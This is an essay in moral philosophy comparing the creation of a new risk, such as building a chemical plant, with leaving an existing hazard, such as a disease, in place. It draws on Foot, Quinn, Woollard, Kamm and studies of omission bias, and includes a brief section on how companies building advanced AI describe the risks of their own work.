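# Moral responsibility for creating a future risk compared with leaving an existing hazard in place

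## The question and the ideas it rests on

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that deals with when people may expose others to possible harm and what they owe if that harm occurs. One question is whether creating a danger differs morally from leaving an existing one in place when the harm at stake is equal, and if so, why. For example, a company that opens a chemical works creates a chance of future deaths, while a government that puts off repairs to a cracked dam leaves in place a chance of deaths that already existed. Philosophers have argued for decades about causing harm and failing to prevent it, but mostly with examples in which everybody knows what will happen. Until recently they gave risk no systematic treatment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007).

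### A plant and a disease

Suppose a disease kills 10 people a year in a town. A company could build a plant to make a cure that would prevent all 10 deaths, but each year the plant would have a 1% chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 of its neighbours. The expected number of deaths is therefore 10 a year whether or not the company builds the plant. Is building the plant morally equivalent to leaving the disease alone?

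The totals are equal, but the likely outcomes are very different. Without the plant, the disease kills about 100 people over ten years. With the plant, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies of either cause in that time, and a chance of just under 10% that at least a thousand people die. The chance that the plant has had an accident does not pass one half until its 69th year.

The danger also moves from some people to others. Suppose the town has 10,000 residents, including the 1,000 neighbours, and all are equally likely to catch the disease. Each resident then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying of it in a year. Once the plant is running, the other 9,000 residents are free of that danger, but each neighbour's yearly risk of being killed rises tenfold, to 1 in 100.

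The case builds on a well-known example from Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), in which a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who cannot be moved. Doctors who have too little of a drug may give it to five people rather than one, but Foot thought that making the gas was surely different, even though the numbers are the same and nobody wants the sixth patient dead. In her example, the death is certain and making the gas would save more people than it killed. In the plant case, the death is only a risk and the numbers on each side are equal, so it is an open question whether her objection still applies when the risk is 1%.

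### Permission, blame and repair

"Morally equal" can mean several things, and people who disagree about the plant are often answering different questions.

One question is whether the company may build. That has to be judged ex ante, by what people can know beforehand, rather than ex post, by what in fact happened. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, engineers must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before one very heavy transport crosses it. Without the work, there is a 50% chance that the bridge will collapse. The engineers leave it as it is, and it holds. Few people would say that this outcome makes their decision right.

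Another question is who must answer for the deaths and whether anyone is to blame. People are answerable when they owe others an account of what they did, and blameworthy, roughly, when they have no good account to give. Breaking a stricter duty does not always deserve more blame. The philosopher Warren Quinn illustrated this with an example about privacy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. It takes less to justify the police in entering a home uninvited than to justify an ordinary citizen in doing so. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse, because blame depends far more on motive and expected harm than on how easily the right can be overridden. If Quinn is correct, building the plant could be much harder to justify than leaving the disease alone, yet a council that left the disease alone out of spite could deserve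 as much blame as a company that built out of greed. Foot likewise observed that a parent who starves a child may be as much a murderer as one who uses poison.

Another question is repair, or who must compensate the injured or put things right. Foot remarked that the gassed patient's relatives would presumably win if they sued the hospital. She took this as a sign that the gas case differs from the scarce drug case and did not argue for a duty to compensate, but such a duty could well be independent of blame. If the company builds with the town's agreement and the best engineering available, and the accident happens anyway in the third year, perhaps it acted permissibly and nobody was at fault. The bereaved families may still have a claim on it, since it ran the plant and they suffered the loss. A company that skimped on the safety valves and by luck had no accident for forty years would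 have acted wrongly and would deserve blame, but it would have no deaths to compensate for.

### Harm, hazard and risk

To harm someone is to make her worse off in a way that matters to her, as death, injury and illness do. "Worse off" implies a comparison, and the situation chosen for the comparison is called the baseline. The usual baseline is how she would have been otherwise, but one can also use how she was before or what she had a right to expect. In the plant case, whether the neighbours are harmed may depend on the baseline. They are worse off than they would be with no plant, but perhaps no worse off than if a rival firm had built one on the same site.

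A hazard is a source of possible harm that already exists, such as a disease or an unstable dam. The plant the company is considering would become a hazard once built, and a later owner who inherited it would have to ask whether she may leave it running. Safety engineers distinguish removing a hazard from reducing the risk that comes with it. Replacing a flammable material with one that cannot burn removes the hazard, while installing fire extinguishers only reduces the risk. Engineers prefer removal because as long as the hazard exists, an unforeseen chain of events can set it off. This preference applies to the company too, which may have options besides building and not building, such as finding a process with no lethal stage.

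"Risk" can mean an unwanted event, its cause, or its probability. In technical work it usually means the probability multiplied by the severity, a usage that spread after an American study of reactor safety in 1975. It is clearer to use "risk" for the chance of harm and "expected harm" for that chance multiplied by the size of the harm. Imposing a risk then means exposing another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. In these terms, the disease and the plant carry the same expected harm but very different risks.

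Expected harm is easy to calculate but hard to trust when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) considers a new AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, which gives an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. He thinks such a figure deserves very serious weight, but he would not base a prohibition on it alone, because decision theorists still disagree about how to handle such cases. The plant's figures of 1% and 1,000 deaths are well within the range where the multiplication makes sense, though the case is artificial because it assumes somebody knows the probability.

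### Why consequentialists and their rivals disagree

Consequentialism is the view that only the value of outcomes decides what one ought to do. Non-consequentialist views also give weight to such things as rights, duties and agreements. Many of them draw on the distinction between negative and positive duties, which Foot made central. A negative duty is a duty to refrain from injuring people, for instance by killing or robbing them. A positive duty is a duty to aid them, and Foot extended the term to cover acts of charity that nobody strictly owes. To illustrate the difference, she noted that most people in rich countries let strangers abroad starve. She thought there was surely something wrong with them for doing so, but she called it nonsense to pretend that only the law separates this from sending the strangers poisoned food.

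For a consequentialist, the 10 expected deaths from the plant weigh the same as the 10 from the disease, because a death is equally bad whatever caused it. She would build the plant if the disease killed 11 people a year, but not if it killed 9. Who created the danger can matter to her only through its effects, for instance if the neighbours live in fear, or if a company that gets away with one dangerous plant goes on to build five. Most non-consequentialists think that the origin of the danger matters in itself. They hold that the company has a negative duty not to kill the neighbours and at most a positive duty to help the sick, and they agree with Foot that negative duties are generally stricter. On that view, only a disease considerably deadlier than the plant would justify building it. Foot left room for such exceptions, since she did not claim that injuring one person to aid others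 is always wrong, whatever the balance of good and evil.

Consequentialists disagree among themselves about how to treat chance, so their split with non-consequentialists is less clean than it looks. The most common rule is to maximise expected value, which leaves no room for special caution about large disasters if every death counts equally. Take a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty do. The second has half the expected deaths, so anyone who follows the rule must prefer it, however much she dreads losing fifty people at once. A consequentialist can reject the rule and give extra weight to the worst outcome, in which case she will probably leave the plant unbuilt. But her reason is the size of the disaster, so she would worry just as much about a natural hillside with a 1% yearly chance of burying a thousand people. The fact that no one had put the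 hillside there would make no difference to her, though it usually would to a non-consequentialist.

### What sets a created risk apart

Several differences between the plant and the disease tend to occur together, and it is easy to credit one with the work of another. Doing harm, for example, is not the same as making harm certain. A poisoner whose doses have a 20% chance of failing has still killed her victim if he dies, whereas someone who alone can water a houseplant, and never does, guarantees its death while only allowing it. The differences that matter most are these:

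- The company would start the process that kills the neighbours, while nobody started the disease.
- The disease kills every year, while the plant will most likely go for decades without killing anyone.
- An accident would kill a thousand people at once, and the disease never kills more than a few at a time.
- The town knows the toll of the disease from its records, but the accident rate of a new kind of plant is an expert's estimate.
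- The disease threatens people alive today, while an accident in fifty years would kill some who are not yet born, and who might never have existed if the plant had not changed the town.
- A careless operator or a saboteur may have to act before the plant harms anyone, whereas the disease needs no one's decision.
- If another firm stands ready to build the same plant, the company's refusal may spare the neighbours nothing.
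- The neighbours bear the danger for a benefit that goes mostly to others, and perhaps without having agreed to it.

### Why AI development raises the question

Some companies that build advanced AI describe their own work in similar terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The same filing lists leaps in curing diseases among the possible benefits, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One should not read too much into the warning alone, because companies that go public commonly list many risks, as a finance professor pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of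 risks*, and such lists don't give probabilities. But executives say similar things when securities law doesn't require it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast that humanity might cede control of its future to AI systems and be unable to get it back, according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. He too expects extraordinary benefits.

Häggström compares releasing a powerful new model to a taxi driver's offer to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save the passengers five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. He notes that in the AI case nobody has a reliable probability, far more is at stake, and the developer, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people at risk. He believes these differences strengthen the developer's obligation to hold back. His point about the stakes is the most open to dispute, since a cure for a major disease is worth much more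 than five minutes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, answers that forgoing the technology is not a safe baseline when 170,000 people die every day. AI also differs from the plant case in who is at risk. If the worst warnings are right, everyone on earth is in the position of the plant's neighbours, including the sick, though a patient with months to live has more to gain from an early cure than a healthy twenty-year-old.

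## Doing harm and allowing harm

If the company builds the plant and it explodes, the company will have killed its neighbours, whereas if it leaves the disease alone, it will only have let the patients die. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, uses two cases to show how much this difference ordinarily matters to people. In both, a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital at once. In the first case, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but he would then miss his treatment, so he drives on and Victor dies. In the second, the boulder is blocking Bob's only road, and he pushes it out of the way. It rolls down the slope and kills Victor. Although the outcome is the same, most people think that Bob may drive on in the first case but may not push the boulder in the second.

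The constraint against doing harm is the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equal harm. Its defenders must explain how doing harm differs from allowing it, and why the difference should matter when the victims suffer the same harm either way.

### Drawing the line

Asking whether Bob causes Victor's death does not adequately distinguish pushing the boulder from driving on, because omissions can be causes too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on most current theories of causation, the failure to water a houseplant is a cause of its death. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore has to be between two ways of being a cause.

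Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person relates to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. A person can initiate the sequence, for example by pushing a boulder, or sustain it when it would otherwise have stopped. They can also enable it by removing a barrier that would have halted it, or forbear to prevent it, which means not halting it when they could. Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing as allowing it, though other philosophers dispute where enabling belongs. The distinction does not depend on whether the person moves. Foot observed that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance, and that it would be odd to say he merely allowed it to be spoiled.

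In the plant case, the company would initiate the sequence that ends with the neighbours' deaths. If it left the disease alone, it would choose not to prevent a sequence that nobody started. Later owners are harder to classify. Someone who buys the plant in its tenth year and keeps feeding chemicals into the reactor seems to sustain the danger, so if it explodes she has done harm. Someone who buys the site after production has ended and leaves the old tanks to rust has neither initiated the danger nor sustained it. If a tank gives way, then on Foot's account she has only allowed the deaths, even if the same gas kills the same people.

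On one reading of Foot, a person can only allow a harm that is already on its way. Warren Quinn objected with the case of a helpful man who usually fires up his aged neighbour's furnace before the fuel runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. He has let the neighbour die, although it seems odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before the man left. In her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard replies that the sequence of events leading to the harm can begin at any time, as long as it is suitably independent of the agent's behaviour. A company that makes no preparations for next year's epidemic would therefore still be allowing harm. But she admits that Foot's account is incomplete until someone explains what this independence is, because in another sense every harm that people allow depends on how they behave.

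On Quinn's own account, a person does harm if her most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if her most direct contribution is an inaction. Bob acts when he drives on, but his driving contributes to Victor's death only in that it explains why he did not stop the boulder. Quinn added that an object can act on its user's behalf. Suppose you are on a train to rescue some drowning people, you see someone tied to the track ahead, and you choose not to stop the train because you want to reach your destination. In Quinn's view you kill the person on the track, because the train is taking you where you want to go. If he is right, the owner of a fully automatic plant who leaves it running for the sake of its product may kill people without touching a switch. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out a weakness in the account, which is that Quinn never explains what makes a piece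 of behaviour an action, and so gives no reason not to describe pushing the boulder as a failure to leave it where it was.

Bennett proposed a test based on all the ways a person could have behaved at the time. If most of them would not have led to the harm, her relevance to it is positive, which corresponds roughly to doing harm. If most of them would have led to it anyway, her relevance is negative. A gardener who pours salt on a slug is positively relevant to its death, because the slug would have survived nearly anything else she might have done. If she instead leaves it in the path of a car, she is negatively relevant, because it would have died in nearly every other case too.

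Quinn replied with two cases. In one, dust is settling on an electric circuit and will set off an explosion that kills Bill unless Henry moves, however slightly. In the other, a motion detector will set off the explosion if Henry moves at all. On Bennett's test, Henry does harm if he sits still while the dust settles, and merely allows it if he waves an arm in front of the detector, which seems the wrong way round. It also seems that Henry may let the dust settle if he has to stay still to save five other people, but may not set off the detector to save five.

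Bennett answered that people rarely meet cases in which staying still is almost the only way to produce a result, so they assume too quickly that staying still is always allowing. He has one good example, in which a man finds himself sitting on someone's chest and she suffocates because he does not move. That looks very much like killing her. But the example shows only that a person can do harm by staying still. It does not explain how waving at the detector could be a way of allowing harm. Cases with a second assassin standing by are also a problem for Bennett.

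Bennett's test gives the expected answer about the plant, since most things the company might do would not blow up its neighbours, and most would leave the disease to run its course. But hardly anyone thinks that the number of alternatives matters morally, and Bennett himself held that the difference between doing and allowing does not matter in itself. He thought that people confuse it with how hard a harm is to avoid. Refraining from killing is usually easy and rescuing people is often hard, but where the two are equally hard he saw no moral difference. For a firm with only one product to sell, giving up the plant might be harder than building it.

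Woollard went back to Foot's sequences and tried to explain what it takes to be part of one. Some facts are positive, for instance that a boulder is rolling downhill, and she calls these substantial. Others are absences, such as that no wall stood in the boulder's way, and these are normally only background conditions. A person does harm if a chain of substantial facts leads from her behaviour to the harm. She allows it if her behaviour matters only through an absence. (There is an exception for barriers that belong to the victim, which bears on cases where somebody removes another person's protection.)

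The harm from the plant is easy to trace to the company. The company built the reactor, the reactor overheated, gas escaped, and the neighbours breathed it. The company is connected to the deaths from the disease through the absence of a cure. The same would be true if it tore down a half-built plant, even though demolition takes considerable action. Woollard adds that people do not usually speak of doing harm when the sequence leading to it depends on a series of unlikely coincidences, but she leaves open how much that matters. An explosion at the plant is unlikely in any given year, but the experts estimated its probability beforehand, so the company could hardly call it a coincidence.

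A more serious problem is that in many clear cases of killing, the causal chain from act to death includes an absence. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair 2015), a review of her later book, gives the example of a stabbing victim who dies because no blood reaches his brain. Gas from the plant might likewise kill by driving the oxygen out of the air. Woollard's book counts an absence as substantial when it is contrary to what people normally take for granted, as air without oxygen would be. Blair replies that in a long war where oxygen-consuming bombs are common, such air surprises nobody, yet the bomber still kills. He seems to be right, since whether the company kills its neighbours should not depend on how used they are to leaks. The account needs revision here, although the plant itself is fairly easy to classify on either Foot's version or Woollard's.

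### Why the line might matter

Woollard argues in a survey article that without the distinction between doing and allowing harm, morality would either permit people to kill to protect their personal projects or require them to make constant sacrifices to save others' lives. Some consequentialists accept that demand for sacrifice, so the constraint against doing harm needs a separate defence.

Quinn's defence begins with a person's say over his own body. If killing and letting die were morally equivalent, others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose. His refusal would prevail only when he stood to lose more, and in those cases weighing the gains and losses would protect him whether he refused or not. So he would have no real say, and his body would in effect belong to the community. If the disease killed 11 people a year and the plant killed 10 on average,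 the neighbours' objections would make no difference.

The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder called Quinn's argument "a funny sort of defense of negative rights". She objects that it shows at most that people need some protection that does not give way whenever others would gain, not that this must be protection against the harm that others do. She suggests that one could instead put the rights of children ahead of those of adults, or rights over the upper half of the body ahead of rights over the lower half. Such rules look arbitrary, but she thinks their rationale is no worse than Quinn's.

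Woollard replies that for something to belong to a person, others must not interfere with it without permission, and that person must be free to use it for his own purposes. The legal philosopher A. M. Honoré had identified both requirements in ownership. A car is not really yours if anyone who needs it may drive it away, or if you must hand it over whenever that would do more good.

On her account, a causal imposition occurs when a chain of substantial facts runs from one person's behaviour to something that belongs to another. A normative imposition occurs when morality requires a person to put her body or goods at someone else's service. Doing harm is a causal imposition on the victim, while a duty to prevent harm is a normative imposition on whoever has to prevent it. The constraint against doing harm, together with a permission to allow harm when preventing it is burdensome, guards against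 both. A rule that protected only the upper half of the body would not give the same protection, because it would leave the legs at everyone's disposal. Belonging requires nothing further, since your body is still yours if the person beside you keeps a spare umbrella shut while a cloudburst soaks you.

A critic can ask why bodies should belong to people in this strong sense rather than a weaker one that is neutral between doing and allowing. Woollard answers that only the strong sense properly recognises a person's relationship to his own body. A consequentialist will not find this decisive, because she can support rules about bodies and property for the good they do without thinking they have any more basic justification. But the argument does show that she has to accept that even a person's body is not fully his own if others have enough to gain.

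The protection has limits. You can be required to use your car to take a stranger with a heart attack to hospital, and other people are allowed to make your eardrums vibrate by talking. Blair reports that Woollard, in her later book, holds that people must make substantial one-off sacrifices when they are personally involved in an emergency, and smaller regular contributions towards ongoing needs. A disease that kills 10 people every year creates an ongoing need, so the company could owe the town something even if it is allowed to refuse to build.

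If Woollard is right, the permission to allow harm protects what belongs to the person who declines to help. A firm could appeal to this permission because it owns its laboratories. A government that put off repairing the cracked dam would also be allowing harm, but it would lack this defence because it holds its budget on behalf of the people below the dam, among others.

Frances Kamm, another defender of the distinction, considers what the victim loses. On her view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone whom others let die loses only life he would have had with their help at that time, whereas a murder victim normally loses life he had independently of the murderer. In the plant case, the sick would lose what the company could have given them, while the neighbours would lose what they already had. Kamm also points out that saving people imposes on the rescuer. A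 driver who swerves into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian avoids imposing on her, but if he swerves into the tree to save her from something else, he accepts an imposition for her sake.

Letting die always has these features, but some killings have them too, and Kamm thinks that those killings are morally equivalent to letting die. This might be true of killing a few of the neighbours. Suppose the cure is a drug that patients have to take every day. After ten years, about ten of the thousand neighbours would be alive only because the plant was still making the drug, and an explosion would take from them only what the plant was giving them. For the other 990 or so, Kamm's reason for treating killing as worse would fully apply.

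Samuel Scheffler argues that anyone who holds herself to a moral requirement sees herself as someone who must regulate her conduct by reasons. Regulating her conduct is something she does, so she already accepts special responsibility for what she does. Scheffler then argues that moral requirements must reflect this responsibility. If they required only that each person make the best use of every opportunity, she would have to regard her own agency as merely a means of producing outcomes. People do not treat one another that way when they assign blame, because whether someone deserves blame does not depend on whether blaming her would do any good. The argument supports some distinction between doing and allowing harm, but it does not settle which one. The neighbours also play a surprisingly small part in it, although they are the ones who would complain.

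Yet it is hard to base a constraint against doing harm on the interests of victims. Preston-Roedder points out in *Civic Trust* (2017) that someone who accepts such a constraint will refuse to harm a person even when that is the only way to save several others from the same harm. If she cared only about potential victims' interests, she would do whatever led to the least harm. He proposes instead that following such constraints makes people worthy of trust. Strangers can ride a bus together without fear, for example, because they can rely on one another's concern or respect.

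This kind of trust is compatible with some risk. Police officers who are willing to chase a violent criminal by car, though they might injure a bystander, keep it as long as the danger is proportionate to the good they can expect to do. The company would have trouble claiming that its danger is proportionate, because it offers the town no gain in expected lives and would raise the neighbours' own risk of death tenfold. The neighbours would therefore have good reason to be wary of it.

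### Arguing from matched pairs

James Rachels tried to show that the distinction makes no moral difference in itself by comparing two men who each plan to drown a young cousin in the bath. Smith carries out his plan, while Jones finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels expected readers to agree that Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's. Because the cases are otherwise the same, he concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that typical killings must be worse for other reasons.

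Several philosophers have disputed the comparison between Smith and Jones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Scott Hill notes that Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, while Smith never had the chance merely to let him die. Hill therefore imagines a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and kills him anyway, which seems worse than what Smith or Jones did. Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the cousin back to life. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Trammell suggested that both men's malice is so overwhelming that people may miss a difference between what they did.

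Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, found a deeper fault in Rachels's method. Rachels can draw a general conclusion from one pair of cases only by assuming that each feature of an act adds a fixed amount to its wrongness, whatever its other features. But a feature might multiply the effect of others, or matter only when they are present. Kagan also argued that a different pair can give the opposite result. In Bob's boulder cases, for example, killing seems much worse than letting die. If a single pair could settle the question, killing would be both worse than letting die and no worse. For the same reason, the boulder cases can't establish the constraint on their own.

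Quinn points out that breaking a stricter duty need not deserve more blame, which undermines much of what is left of Rachels's argument. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so they can be equally wicked even if the constraint against doing harm is correct. The constraint makes a difference only when there is some reason in favor of the harmful course, as there is when a plant would cure people.

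### Framing and omission bias

Another objection concerns where these intuitions come from. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group read that plan A would save 200 people, while plan B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose A. Another group read about the same plans described in terms of deaths. Under plan A, 400 people would die, while plan B had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of this group, 22% chose A. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than a missed gain, and that the wording affects whether they see an outcome as one or the other.

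McDonald and colleagues (2021) later pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on how such wording affects moral judgments. In studies that showed each wording to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50, meaning that the groups' averages differed by half a standard deviation. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, reduced the effect to 0.22, so wording does affect moral judgment, but usually only slightly.

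People who object to killing may only be reacting to a loss, which would weaken the case for the constraint against doing harm. The plant's neighbours seem to lose their lives, while patients who get no cure seem only to miss a gain. Kamm replied with a case in which everyone stands to lose. You are driving five healthy people to hospital for an anti-venom, because poisonous snakes will soon reach the town and kill everyone who has not had it. You can arrive in time only by driving over a healthy person who is blocking the road. Killing her still seems wrong, though the five will otherwise lose their lives just as she would. Kamm's case is a good answer to the claim that aversion to loss explains the whole intuition, but it does not show that the intuition is reliable everywhere. The philosopher Colombo argues that it is trustworthy in standard cases and less so in unusual ones. On that view,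 the intuition is less trustworthy when applied to the plant, because creating a 1% chance of disaster is hardly a standard case of killing.

Psychologists have also studied the preference for harmful omissions over harmful acts, which they call omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, found that people hesitated to vaccinate a hypothetical child if the vaccine could be fatal, even when death from the disease was much more likely. This closely resembles the plant case, and a critic can say that the same instinct makes people refuse in both. But the child put at risk by the vaccine is also the child it protects from the disease. Nobody would be using her body for other people's benefit, so Quinn's and Woollard's reasons for the constraint give little support to the reluctance. The reluctance is probably a mistake, but that doesn't refute a constraint against sacrificing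 one person for others. It does show that people can feel strongly about the difference between acting and not acting even when little justifies the feeling.

*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) is the classic demonstration that people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. In one of its stories, a club tennis player knows that his opponent in tomorrow's final is allergic to a pepper in the house salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while his opponent orders it. Each participant judged all the versions, which might have prompted people to look for a difference. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) therefore repeated the experiment with 313 Americans online, each of whom saw only one version of each story. They still judged harmful acts to be more immoral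 than harmful omissions, with effects of d = 0.45 to 0.47. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen participant who judged the act would be harsher than a randomly chosen participant who judged the omission about 62% of the time.

A preregistered meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found almost the same effect size, g = 0.45, where g is a measure similar to d. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there was some sign of publication bias, though the effect remained after most corrections for it. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, which used users' verdicts on real disputes, found a related but smaller gap. Users judged 35% of people who had concealed something to be in the wrong, compared with 43% of those who had deliberately misled somebody.

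These results do little to confirm or refute Quinn's constraint. Participants in Jamison and colleagues' experiment also thought that the people who acted had intended the harm more and had done more to cause it, so part of the difference in their moral judgments may reflect suspicions about motive. In addition, most of the questions concern how immoral or blameworthy somebody was, whereas Quinn's constraint is about what can justify an act. Nothing justifies the tennis player whether he speaks or keeps quiet, so Quinn would not have been refuted even if participants had judged both versions equally bad.

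Perhaps more troublingly, Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral opinion of an act affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If people call something "doing" partly because they already disapprove of it, the label cannot be an independent reason for disapproval. Woollard can accept this more easily than most, since on her account the classification openly depends on claims about what belongs to whom.

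### New threats and redirected threats

Even if killing is harder to justify than letting die, it might matter whether the killer creates a new threat or only redirects one. Foot compared two cases. In the first, a judge can prevent a riot that would kill five people by framing and executing an innocent man. In the second, the driver of a runaway trolley can steer away from five people towards one. She thought it would be wrong for the judge to execute the man but not for the driver to steer towards the one. She argued that the judge must choose between killing one and letting five die, while the driver will kill somebody whatever he does and so should kill fewer.

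Judith Jarvis Thomson changed the case by giving the choice to a bystander at a switch, who can either let five people die or turn the trolley and kill one. Most people still think that she may turn it, so Foot's explanation must be incomplete. In 2008 Thomson changed her mind. She imagined that the bystander could also turn the trolley onto herself, which few people would do. In that case, Thomson argued, the bystander may not turn it onto a stranger, any more than she may steal someone's wallet to give to charity. Thomson held that turning it onto him is wrong even when the bystander cannot sacrifice herself. Fitzpatrick replied that theft is wrong except in exceptional cases, and that the trolley case is exceptional. He also argued that morality cannot demand such extreme self-sacrifice, though the reasons to limit the damage remain strong. The company's directors could apply Thomson's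 reasoning by asking whether they would live next to the plant themselves.

Defenders of the usual verdict, that the bystander may turn the trolley, often say that the bystander only diverts a threat that was already going to kill someone. A council that opens a sluice and sends a flood down a street with fewer houses does much the same. Building the plant kills the neighbours through a process that did not exist before, like the fumes in Foot's hospital, rather than by diverting the disease to them. Someone can therefore accept the usual verdict and still object to the plant.

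Derek Parfit used the bystander case to argue that it makes no difference in itself which group a threat is heading for. In reply, Kamm imagined a version with five people on each track. If killing and letting die were morally equivalent, the bystander could toss a coin. Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not turn the trolley, so if turning it is permissible in the usual case, that must be because it saves more people. This is the trolley case closest to the plant, because the expected deaths are equal. A person who would kill one to save five can consistently refuse to build the plant when ten deaths are expected either way.

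A consequentialist can answer that with equal numbers it does not matter what the bystander does, and that people favour leaving the switch alone only out of omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests language models for that bias. In one example, a model counts as biased if it would neither ask a friend to put down a badly injured deer nor stop him when he was about to do it, because it prefers inaction whatever the result. By that standard Kamm's bystander is biased too, since she would leave the trolley alone whichever five people it was heading for. But the standard assumes that only a preference between outcomes can be a good reason, which Kamm denies. Her case is less help with the uncertainty about whether the plant will ever explode. The five people on the other track will certainly die if the bystander turns the trolley, while each of the plant's neighbours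 has a 99% chance of getting through the year without an accident.

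## Exposing people to a risk of harm

The constraint against doing harm is hard to apply when the harm may never happen. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how improbable a violation of someone's rights has to be before the act that might lead to it is allowed. The constraint cannot rule out every act that might kill an innocent person, because then nobody could drive a friend to the airport. It also cannot rule out only acts that are certain to kill, because almost no act is certain to kill, and even a gun held to someone's head can misfire.

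Nozick considered the view that an act violates a person's rights once the expected harm to her reaches a fixed threshold. But the natural rights tradition treats even the theft of a penny as a violation, so the threshold could be no higher than the harm of losing a penny. A threshold that low would forbid many ordinary activities.

### Whether a risk is itself a harm

One way to apply the constraint to the plant is to say that the company harms its neighbours on the day it starts the reactor, whether or not an accident follows. Claire Finkelstein defended this view in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), where she argued that people have an interest in not facing danger, so raising someone's chance of injury makes her worse off in itself. John Oberdiek reaches a related conclusion by comparing a risk to a trap hidden on a path. The trap takes a safe route away from a walker even if she never goes that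 way, and he thinks a risk likewise leaves her with fewer safe options and so with less autonomy. On both views, the company certainly does something to each of its thousand neighbours, though something much less serious than killing her.

Stephen Perry denies that a risk is a harm, and his argument depends on what a probability is. "A 1% chance" that a plant will explode may describe what its engineers know, but their ignorance doesn't make anyone's life go worse. Or it may describe how often plants of this type explode. But the plant belongs to many types at once (new plants, plants with double valves, plants run by cautious firms), each with its own accident rate, and nothing about a person living nearby makes any one of those rates her risk.

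An episode that Häggström recounts gives some support to Perry's view that risks are not in themselves harms. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project could not quite rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on earth. Three of them studied the question and reported that ignition was very unlikely but that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. It is hard to name anything that anyone lost by being exposed to the risk that morning, though if risks are harms, everyone alive seemingly suffered one.

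Perry's argument leaves open whether imposing a risk can be wrong, so someone who accepts it still needs an answer to Nozick. Suppose a man loads one round into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. She is no worse off, but he has surely wronged her. Those who believe in rights can say that his reckless disregard for her life violated her rights or failed to treat her as an end in herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* also raises this possibility. This seems the better view of the 1945 test too, because it focuses on what the physicists were prepared to do to other people, given what they knew and what they hoped to gain.

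### How improbable is improbable enough

Many defenders of constraints would answer that an act is permissible only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below some limit, perhaps 0.1%. Critics ask why the limit should be 0.1% rather than 0.2% or 0.01%. Nobody has a good reply, but many useful rules have somewhat arbitrary limits.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) shows that if an absolute prohibition applies only when the risk of violating it exceeds some limit, two acts can each be permitted while doing both is forbidden. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can stop each of them only by shooting him. Under your moral theory, you must kill people who are deliberately attacking others, but you must never kill someone who endangers others by accident. You can't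 be sure which kind of skier either one is. Suppose you may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent skier, one who is endangering others by accident, is at most 5%, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. You may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so you may not shoot both.

If each shot is judged as a separate act, the theory's verdict depends on the number of bullets, and it is hard to believe that this makes a moral difference. Suppose you are a good enough marksman to kill both skiers with one bullet. That single act has a 7.84% chance of killing an innocent person, so the theory forbids it.

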